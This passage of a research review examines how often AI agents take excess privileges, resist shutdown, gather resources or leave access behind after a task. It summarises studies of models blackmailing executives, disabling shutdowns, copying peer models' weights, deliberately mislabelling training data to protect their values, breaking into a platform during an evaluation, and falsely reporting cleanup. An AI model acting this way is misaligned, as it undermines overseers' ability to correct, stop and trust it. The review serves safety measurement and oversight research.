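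But much of the improvement was only delay. Labels reduced DeepSeek-v3.2's overreach on the original count from 18.6% of scenarios to 5.7%, but its use of higher-privilege tools at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. It tried more lower-privilege tools first, then used a higher-privilege one anyway. Instructing agents to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools worked better, particularly when combined with the labels. The combination raised the share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without any higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

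Training can reduce over-privileged choices further. Yang and colleagues showed three small Qwen models examples of careful tool choice, then trained them with a reward that was highest for finishing with only lower-privilege tools and negative for using a higher-privilege tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. Ordinary safety training did not have this effect. When they trained two other models to refuse harmful requests, refusals rose sharply, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

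Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands inside a closed environment. The reward penalized authority beyond what each task required. Successful runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all test runs. On types of task absent from training, the model finished all 1,020 runs safely, compared with 689 before. However, these results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the model from that run finished 98% of tests safely, while the models from the other two finished about 86% each.

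### Newer models and vaguer requests

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in ToolPrivBench. For each request, the models had to choose from twenty "skills" with five levels of privilege. A skill is a written package of instructions for one kind of task. The prompt did not include any instruction to keep privileges low. Claude Opus 4.7 picked a more powerful skill than necessary for 35.5% of 600 requests, and GPT-5.5 did so for 51.2%.

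The two rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. They were 3.3% and 16.7% when the wording made the necessary level of authority fairly clear, and 77.3% and 84.0% when it suggested a wider scope than the job had.

In a second task, Li and colleagues assigned models the skill, gave them a document describing its limits, and asked them to choose the right tools. Models failed 45% to 67% of the time, and nearly every model failed more than 75% of the time when a broader tool needed fewer details filled in. Choosing any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as a failure, even if the tool was harmless.

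The models chose too much privilege more often than too little, though they made both errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the models always err towards more privilege, but their failure rate leaves out choices with too little privilege to complete the request. Those made up 5% to 11% of answers on skills and 17% to 29% on tools. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, chose too much in 47% of the tool tasks and too little in 26%.

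The results also show no steady trend with capability. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on both tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these studies includes the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later in 2026, so it is unclear whether those behave differently.

### Pop-ups and permission prompts

Agents that operate phones face a similar choice whenever an app asks for access to the microphone or contacts. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes tests of four models on 67 tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, a pop-up appeared, sometimes asking for a permission the task needed and sometimes for one it didn't. For example, while an agent was setting a morning alarm, the clock app asked to use the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Gemini 3 Flash allowed 69% of the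 unnecessary requests, Qwen3-VL 56%, Doubao 27% and GPT-5 26%.

The models' answers depended heavily on whether the requesting app matched the task. During a calendar task, the four models together allowed 26 of 32 requests from the calendar app and none of 32 otherwise identical requests from a music app. In another trial, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar app. The models allowed 43 of 56 of these requests during a calendar task, but only 6 of 41 during a music task.

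Unnecessary grants fell to 1.5% or less for every model when the models were instructed to check step by step whether the task strictly needed the permission. The instruction also led the models to refuse requests they should have allowed. GPT-5's approval of necessary permissions, for example, fell from 68% to 16%.

In these tests, the app receives the permission, not the agent. Carelessly granting a clock app microphone access therefore gives AI systems no additional permissions, unless the app itself runs an AI system.

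People who supervise agents are not much more careful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the agent asked for too much. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. Among testers who saw it after fifty or more other prompts, about 5% refused.

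Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 599 security-relevant outcomes in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and found that switching to full access raises the share the agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. Users can therefore give an agent far more authority with one click than it would gain by choosing the wrong tool.

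### What an over-privileged choice reveals

Agents might take more permission than they need because they tend to seek power, because they use whatever access gets the task done, or because they imitate people's carelessness with permissions.

When nothing has gone wrong, agents mostly don't choose powerful tools, though one would expect them to if they valued power for its general usefulness. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, the first tool an agent called was a higher-privilege one in 0.2% to 12.9% of scenarios, depending on the model, compared with 50% for a random choice. Overreach also sometimes destroys access. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding products received the same request to tidy up, and three deleted an old settings file of a kind that often contains passwords and keys. An agent trying to collect access would have had some reason to keep the file.

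The habit of using whatever works fits the results better. It would explain why errors, vague requests and convenient shortcuts all raise the rates. Some of the models' written reasoning also supports this explanation. After a temporary error, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote that an administrator's override "might be the way to go". Gemini, given the odd request about playlists, wrote that "in order to proceed I need to allow this request". This reasoning is weaker evidence than the rates because it may not reflect what produced the choice.

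Anthropic separates the incidents in its own records into overeager help, honest mistakes, and cases in which a model pursues a goal of its own. It reports that it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. One agent looked for other credentials after a login error. In a later case, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. Both look like clumsy attempts to finish a job, but Anthropic is judging its own product, and action logs seldom establish what a model was trying to do.

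The first two explanations also overlap. An agent that uses administrator rights because they will finish the job is already pursuing an instrumental goal in the narrow sense. Instrumental convergence would also give the agent a reason to want the access after the job is over. ToolPrivBench can't detect this second reason, since every tool it offers also completes the task. A better test would offer access that has no downside and no use for the current job, like the spare key in the discussion of Tarsney's theorem, and count how often agents take it.

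One possible explanation is imitation, since models learn from text and code that people wrote, including many workflows with excessive permissions. Models trusted the calendar app much as people trust familiar apps, but only when the task involved the calendar. To separate imitation from habit, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the careless examples, which none of these studies did.

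When measuring how much excess permission agents hold, it hardly matters why they kept it, because an access key left active out of habit works as well as one kept on purpose.

How to remove the tendency could depend heavily on its cause. If agents overreach mainly because tools fail, then more reliable tools and training in patience should solve most of the problem. If they copy people, better examples should help. If a model had acquired a goal that extra access serves, penalties for visible overreach might only teach it when to hold back, and a falling score would be poor evidence that the goal was gone. DeepSeek's response to the labels shows that, even without such a goal, a score can improve while the agent uses powerful tools more often. Tu and Tu's results are encouraging because the restraint carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but those tasks used the same environment and automatic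 checks as the training.

### Taking a permission and keeping it

These percentages can't be used directly in the equation for the stock, because every ToolPrivBench scenario contains a temptation, and in most of them something also breaks. Both presumably happen less often in ordinary work.

Figures from real use are scarce and hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, an automatic check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. False alarms alone could account for that. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 10% of sessions would contain a false alarm if each session had 26 actions.

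The larger gap is that ToolPrivBench records whether an agent uses a powerful tool, but not whether it keeps that access after the task ends. An agent that forces one enrolment through as an administrator has overreached, but it may have no access left a minute later. Another agent could choose the least powerful tool every time, leave its login active, and still get a perfect score. Even the "temporal persistence" scenarios count long-lasting changes of any kind, many of which give the agent no further access. How long permissions last depends largely on the systems that issue them.

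To estimate the flow, one would need to multiply the chance that an agent takes an unnecessary permission by the chance that it fails to give the permission back, then add the permissions it needed at first and kept after it no longer needed them. These studies measure only the first of these. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system that would make the others measurable. An agent would borrow extra authority for a limited time, each minute would use up part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent would have an explicit command for handing the authority back. They have not yet tried the system on working agents. Logs from such a trial would show how often an agent that had finished its job gave back the authority before the time ran out.

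## How often agents avoid shutdown or gather resources

An agent can give up a permission after finishing a job without affecting the job, but a shutdown halfway through would stop it from finishing. Most experiments on shutdown have agents face it partway through a job.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the research group Palisade Research asked language models to solve a series of maths problems on a computer, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model got around the shutdown and kept answering questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade tested thirteen models, and that the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

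Resistance rates varied widely with the instructions Palisade gave. Asking the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the request made clear that it applied even if the task was unfinished. When Palisade told Grok 4 that the request took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

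Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediate compliance as resistance, even a harmless attempt to hand in the answers early. Gemini complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs. It complied in 84% when instructed to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 when also instructed to put this before the maths. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it and that its own files would be wiped. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

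A participant in a one-week research sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments on o4-mini. Although told to allow the shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It resisted in none of 100 runs with Google DeepMind's wording.

The most useful result on slight tendencies comes from a control experiment in which Google DeepMind reused the original, unclarified instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Only staying on after finishing the task counts as overreach here, and Gemini never did that in 1,000 runs.

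### Blackmail, and a perfect score

In the best-known shutdown experiment, in 2025, Anthropic gave sixteen models control of a fictional company's email. Each model could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that would pursue the opposite of its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Anthropic had written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement, and found that models preferred ethical options when they had any.

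According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic now thinks that earlier models learned the behaviour mostly from text before safety training, and that safety training failed to remove it because that training was mainly chat without tool use.

In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on examples in which it had behaved well in similar stories. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the model's reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, also reduced it to 3%.

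A zero on this test is hard to interpret, though. According to the system card that Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often remarked that the stories looked like tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar stories, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In September 2026, despite perfect scores on the blackmail test, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

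### Models that protect other models

Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether models would act to keep other models running. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* did so at least some of the time. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not ask the model to protect the other one, but it could read about their past dealings.

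In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task. The researchers don't know why models protect other models, but suggest it could come from role-play, patterns in the training text, safety training that made their idea of harm too broad, or a real preference for preserving models. They have not yet tested whether a model would do the same to save a human employee's job. That test would help distinguish a general reluctance to cause harm from a special concern for machines.

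Models also avoided their own shutdown more often when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same effect in a separate experiment on four models. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A rate measured on a lone agent could therefore be badly wrong for an agent that works alongside others. However, these scenarios made the peer and its fate prominent, and a mention of another agent in an ordinary log may have much less effect.

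Some models also protect another model's behaviour from retraining, which resembles one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, keeping one's present final goals. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 3.3%. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often (GPT-5.5 in 11.1% of calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%), but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

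### Gathering resources

Researchers have measured resource gathering much less than shutdown avoidance. The nearest thing to a systematic test is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. In one of its eleven scenarios, an employee asks an AI assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. In two others, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends cancelling the AI's own upgrade or its wider rollout. In these scenarios, the agent can withhold objections to expanding or upgrading AI systems, but it cannot take anything for itself.

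The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent the email about GPUs, except in scenarios where their goals conflicted with those of the people involved. In those scenarios, they often asked the user for clarification first. Järviniemi and colleagues counted asking as unsanctioned because the email was urgent, but think it may have been quite innocent.

In other studies, agents acquired something extra while working on a task. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro copying weights, one example is Kimi K2.6, which made an unauthorized and undisclosed backup of a model in one of 20 runs of a scenario by Lynch and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra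 System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI based that test on a real incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

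Nobody had asked for the extra step in any of the four cases, but three of them happened in scenarios built to tempt the agent, and the fourth began in a hacking test. None is a clear case of an agent collecting money, accounts or computing time for general use later, which would add most to agents' collective power.

### Why agents resist

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance in Palisade's experiment to ambiguous instructions. The same user had asked the model to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress.

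A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this, because the model worked out that a shutdown would defeat its goal and acted accordingly. The commenter argued that clear instructions stop this behavior only because the model, for now, gives them more weight than its goal, and that no developer can write an instruction against every harmful step that might prove useful. One of the investigators distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it has a particular task to finish, from a general form, in which training has left it with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The investigator thought the narrow form explained all the results. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model that thinks harder will find that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

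The difference matters a lot for the collective argument because a narrow motive ends with the task, so it wouldn't leave a growing number of idle processes behind. An agent whose job has no end, such as watching an inbox, would always have the narrow motive, though. Only a general motive gives an agent a reason to keep running after it has finished its task, and the control experiment showed no sign of one.

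Other experiments fit the narrow explanation less well. In Anthropic's email scenario, some models misbehaved in response to the threat of replacement alone, even when they had no conflicting goal to defend. And the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments did not stress the importance of completing the task. But Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, that found scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompts stopped emphasizing the goal. Businesses almost never use such emphatic language in their prompts.

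An agent that suppresses a message for instrumental reasons should do so less often when suppressing it would change nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether suppression would make a difference and found only small effects, which they take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They add that the cue was fairly subtle, so the models may have missed it. In the labelling experiment, by contrast, a single explicit sentence about consequences moved Opus 4.8 from 3.3% to 74.4%. Some models clearly can act for the sake of a distant result, though in that case the result was moral and brought the model no resources.

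Models may also behave as they do because they notice the test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini ignored the advance warning and did not comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting directives and nudges in a test can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artifact of the set-up. Yet noticing a test doesn't always raise these rates. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether its situation was real, Claude misbehaved more after deciding that the situation was real. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, but there were too few runs to show a difference.

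The evidence suggests that agents avoid ordinary shutdowns mostly because of a mixture of eagerness to finish the task and unclear instructions. It does not rule out a small general tendency to avoid shutdown as well. Google DeepMind accepts that its own results and Palisade's are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, but considers the experiment too noisy to measure one.

### From a staged test to ordinary work

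Assessing the collective argument requires knowing how often agents avoid shutdown or take extra resources in ordinary jobs. That rate depends on how often they have the opportunity and how they behave when they do.

The million agents in the earlier example do ten million jobs a day. If one job in ten million combines a threat of replacement with an executive's secret, and agents respond with blackmail 96% of the time, there will be about one case of blackmail a day. If agents also fail to stop after finishing one job in a thousand, there will be 10,000 of those cases a day, none of which would make the news. We can learn a lot about the blackmail from a staged test, but almost nothing about the failures to stop.

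Researchers also choose scenarios that produce unsanctioned behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their scenarios, and had to alter the scenarios until some appeared. They eventually collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Because they selected scenarios this way, they study how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changes between conditions and put little weight on the rate itself. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and adjusted details to suit particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for scenarios in which it fails.

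Selection can also distort comparisons. Suppose a model doesn't misbehave in a story where it faces replacement, and the researcher keeps changing details until it does. The final rate of misbehavior will be partly due to a lucky combination of details. Removing the threat changes that combination, so the rate will probably fall even if the threat itself had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each change on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and on randomly chosen models.

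Thorstad gives related reasons to be cautious about Palisade's results. The results come from one study of one task, the problem was largely limited to one of thirteen models, and no model did significant harm. The last reason matters less here, because the collective argument doesn't depend on any single agent doing significant harm.

### What a count of zero can hide

Many of the results above are zeros. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

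p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 clean runs that is about 3 in 1,000.

| Test | Runs, all without an event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shutdown after finishing the task | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| o3, shutdown after finishing the task | 500 | 0.6% |
| o4-mini, replication with clarified instructions | 100 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, secret sabotage of a training run | 20 | 14% |

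The true rate may be zero. But if agents kept running after finishing 0.3% of ten million daily jobs, they would add 30,000 extra processes a day, three times the daily number of leftover keys in the earlier example. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of finding no cases.

More runs of the same test would lower these limits only for that test. A thousand runs of one maths exercise are not a sample of the jobs agents do in offices, where instructions are longer, other agents may be present and a shutdown can come at any point.

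Lowering the limit to one in a million, the smallest tendency in the earlier table on how a stock grows, would take about three million clean runs. That is nearly five times as many as Järviniemi and colleagues collected across all their models and scenarios. Companies that run agents could collect that many much faster by recording whether each agent stopped when told to. At ten million jobs a day, three million would take about seven hours. The agents would be doing real work, so there would also be less reason to worry that they had recognized a test.

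## What remains of an agent's gains when its task ends

An agent that takes more access than it needs gains nothing lasting if that access ends when the task does. Suppose again that a million agents each do ten tasks a day, and that one task in a thousand produces a credential nobody needs. If every task takes two hours and every credential stops working when its task ends, about 830 of these credentials exist at any moment. A year later there are still about 830, and each belongs to an agent still working on the task that produced it.

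A large total therefore requires persistence, which the experiments on tool choice and shutdown rarely measure because they mostly end when the task does.

### One day or ninety

Now suppose the credentials stay valid after their tasks end. The agents still produce 10,000 a day. If each credential lasts one day, the number of valid credentials settles at about 10,000. If each lasts 90 days, the number climbs for three months and settles at about 900,000.

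The agents have the same tendency in both cases. Only the expiry date differs, and an administrator or a default setting usually determines it. To bring 900,000 back down to 10,000 by improving the agents instead, developers would have to cut the tendency from one task in 1,000 to one in 90,000.

An average lifetime can hide a small share of credentials that last indefinitely. Suppose agents receive 10,000 credentials a day, of which 99% expire after an hour and nobody revokes the other 1%. After a year, about 410 short-lived credentials exist alongside 36,500 permanent ones, and the permanent ones are still increasing by 100 a day. An inspector who checked only the credentials issued that morning would find that 99% expire within an hour, and would miss the permanent ones accumulated over the year.

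### What carries a gain past the task

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority, such as credentials, child processes, queued messages, timers and reservations. The table uses the word slightly more broadly, for anything that could keep an agent's gain usable.

| Carrier | What ends it | Who can still use it |
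|---|---|---|
| Credential | It expires, or someone revokes it | Anyone with a copy |
| Account | Someone deletes it along with its permissions | Anyone who can log in or issue it a new credential |
| Stored memory | Someone deletes it, including summaries and copies | Later sessions that load it, and anyone who can open the files |
| Scheduled job | It reaches an end date, or someone cancels it | Anyone who can edit it, though it also runs unattended |
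| Running process | It finishes, someone stops it, or the computer restarts | Whoever controls the computer |
| Deployed code | Someone removes or replaces it | Everyone who runs the system it is part of |
| Money | Someone spends it or takes it back | Whoever controls the account |
| Influence on training data | Developers filter out the text before training | Nobody at will, though later models may inherit the effect |

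Credentials are the easiest of these to end because they can expire automatically, but many have no expiry date or last a long time. In Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 45% of organisations had access keys they had not replaced for at least six months.

Access can also outlast its purpose within a single task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared two systems for giving a coding agent temporary access to a file. Both granted the same permissions at the same moments, and the agent completed its tasks equally well under both. One system withdrew the access once the step that needed it was finished, and refused all ten attempts to use it again. The other left the access in place and allowed all ten. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would try to use leftover access.

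Accounts tend to outlast credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking an agent's access, which ends its active session, and removing its identity. If its access is only revoked, the agent may still have a registered account that other systems trust. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. If someone creates one during a project, lets it read a customer database and forgets about it, it remains a permanent, unmonitored way in.

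An agent's memory is often a set of text files that the software adds to the prompt when a session begins. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three agents that programmers run from a command line and found that all three rewrite their own persistent files. Deleting one file may not remove what it contained. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a proper clean-up also has to cover summaries, search indexes, saved plans, learned skills and anything the agent has already shared.

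Some of an agent's gains can last while others lapse. In the tests in *Ring-0 by Default*, scheduled tasks were still there after a session was paused and resumed, but the session's permission setting was not. A scheduled task may therefore outlast the permission it needs to do anything.

Software that an agent installs can be missed in a cleanup. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent installed a package of tools without authorization. Within 18 hours, a second agent responsible for oversight removed the main package and added a rule against such changes, which the first agent acknowledged. But the second agent missed 107 directories of added skills and a damaged index that no longer listed the 17 original skills. A full review fixed both problems by the third day.

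There is little evidence on money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains how permission to buy one item can lead to more than one purchase. The agent may delegate to two others, each allowed to buy one, or repeat an order that had in fact gone through. The extra item belongs to whoever paid for it. To gain money, the agent would need to control an account with a balance left over, and a later session would need access to that account.

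Influencing later models is the slowest way for an agent's gains to outlast its task, and the hardest to trace. Agents publish text, and developers may collect some of it for training. Anthropic thinks its earlier models learned blackmail mostly from text they saw before safety training, which suggests that such text can affect a model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 acted on this route directly in a test, when it mislabelled transcripts that it was told would shape future models. Neither result shows a deployed agent changing its successor. If one did, the change would reach every copy of the new model at once, and revoking an access key would not undo it.

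### Why stopping the agent may not be enough

In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent has reserved something with an outside service and put a message in a queue to complete the transaction. An administrator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that its process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still pick it up and complete the transaction.

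Shutting down that other program could be a mistake, because it may be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang propose that each service refuse the old authority at the point where an action would take effect. In their small test suite, the late action went through when the task was only cancelled, but was blocked when the old authority was also refused. Their system also reports "indeterminate" when it can't check a service, so that a missing response isn't mistaken for a successful shutdown.

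All this depends on knowing what the agent started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording all work that an agent launches, schedules or delegates, and the permissions involved. Even good records can't reverse an effect on another organisation's system.

### Two weeks with agents that kept running

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the most detailed look at these carriers in use. In February 2026 they ran six agents continuously on separate virtual computers, with email accounts, a shared chat server and permission to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores their memory and instructions in files the agents can edit. By default, it also prompts each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the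 agents and tried to make them fail.

Several ordinary requests left programs or scheduled jobs running. When a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch whether it went stale, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but left the existing two running. In another trial, two agents instructed to keep answering each other ended the exchange themselves after about an hour, but one had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

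These leftovers look like the result of careless cleanup. The agents could have scheduled work for themselves at any time, but Shapira and colleagues were surprised that they rarely did so unless their owner told them to. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead, even after being told to act on their own. An agent trying to extend its own operation would presumably have used the scheduler more.

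Ash also once refused to delete its whole memory file, on the grounds that it would then cease to exist as a coherent agent. A researcher who was not its owner had been pressing it to make amends for publishing his name, and Ash had already removed names from the file and agreed to leave the server.

A few days later, Ash deleted all its persistent files, including its memory, after someone impersonating its owner told it to in a new private channel. The earlier case sounds like self-preservation, but who seemed to be asking may have mattered more than what Ash stood to lose. The two cases differ in many ways, and each happened only once.

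Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures were possible, so their results don't show how often failures happen. They also gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's defaults allow and let strangers talk to them, against the project's security advice. But one finding applies more widely. Agents sometimes reported that they had deleted something when it was still there, so companies can't rely on an agent's report that it has cleaned up.

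### What the leftover-authority figures measure

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures, 1% for cloud accounts and 99.8% for GitHub workflows, which are sound evidence of excess authority but weaker evidence of what remains after a task ends.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. Microsoft sells a product for reducing unused permissions, and the figure covers people and ordinary software before AI agents were common. It is low partly because so many permissions exist. An administrator with all 40,000 that Microsoft counted would have to use 400 to reach 1%. The company's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2%, after finding 209 million accounts and other identities in Microsoft customers' systems.

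In the 2023 report, more than 60% of identities had not used any of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Among software identities, the share was over 80%, twice as high as in 2021. Companies are evidently bad at removing unused access, so access left over from AI agents may also last a long time. But this enormous stock of unused access gave nobody any power, at least during those 90 days.

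*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that runs automatically, for example to test new code. The study found that 99.8% of them could change the repository when read access would have been enough, because GitHub gave them write access by default. The figure therefore measures a default setting rather than anything the workflows did.

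It doesn't measure leftover authority either. According to GitHub, the token that gives a workflow its access expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours. If all 10,000 daily credentials in the example were tokens like these, at most 2,500 would exist at once.

A token that lasts a few minutes can still make a permanent change. If a workflow uses its write access to alter a program, the alteration remains after the token expires. Short-lived credentials therefore prevent agents from accumulating credentials, but the changes agents make with them can still accumulate.

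### Whose gain it is

After the session that obtained a credential ends, it is unclear in what sense "the agent" still has it. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the underlying model, the agent (a particular set of instructions, tools and credentials), and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A new session with the same files may inherit the credential, though the authority still comes from whoever delegated it. Another copy of the same model, working for a different company, gets nothing from the credential.

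The next session benefits only if it finds what the last one left. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents work together for eight hours a day. The agents write handoff notes, guides and lists of lessons for their successors. The successors mostly don't read these and rediscover the same lessons, even though they can now search the project's history.

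Gains can also pass to other agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers asked an agent that had learned to download research papers to teach another agent how. The two worked through the differences between their computers until the second could download papers too, a skill it could use without the first agent's credentials.

Often a person benefits from what an agent gained. The operator who controls the account keeps whatever the agent obtained through it, and so does an intruder who obtains the credential. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, and 17% of them involved leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys. Once a key is public, strangers can use it as easily as a later agent can.

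Sometimes nobody gains from what an agent leaves behind. If later agents could find and use only one in a hundred of the 900,000 credentials in the example, only 9,000 would be useful to AI systems. That share could grow if better memory and search made old leftovers usable, so a stock that is harmless today might not remain so, even if no agent took anything new.

### The case for services that forget

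One way to prevent gains from accumulating is to build AI that keeps nothing after its task ends. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that highly capable AI need not be an agent with lasting goals. Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. People could combine these services for big projects and use some to develop others.

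Many language-model agents already work roughly this way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the episodic contract, in which the agent receives a task, completes it and resets. A developer has to check only one episode at a time, because earlier episodes can't affect what the agent does next. Even if a million such agents each had a slight tendency to take extra access, none would keep that access after it reset.

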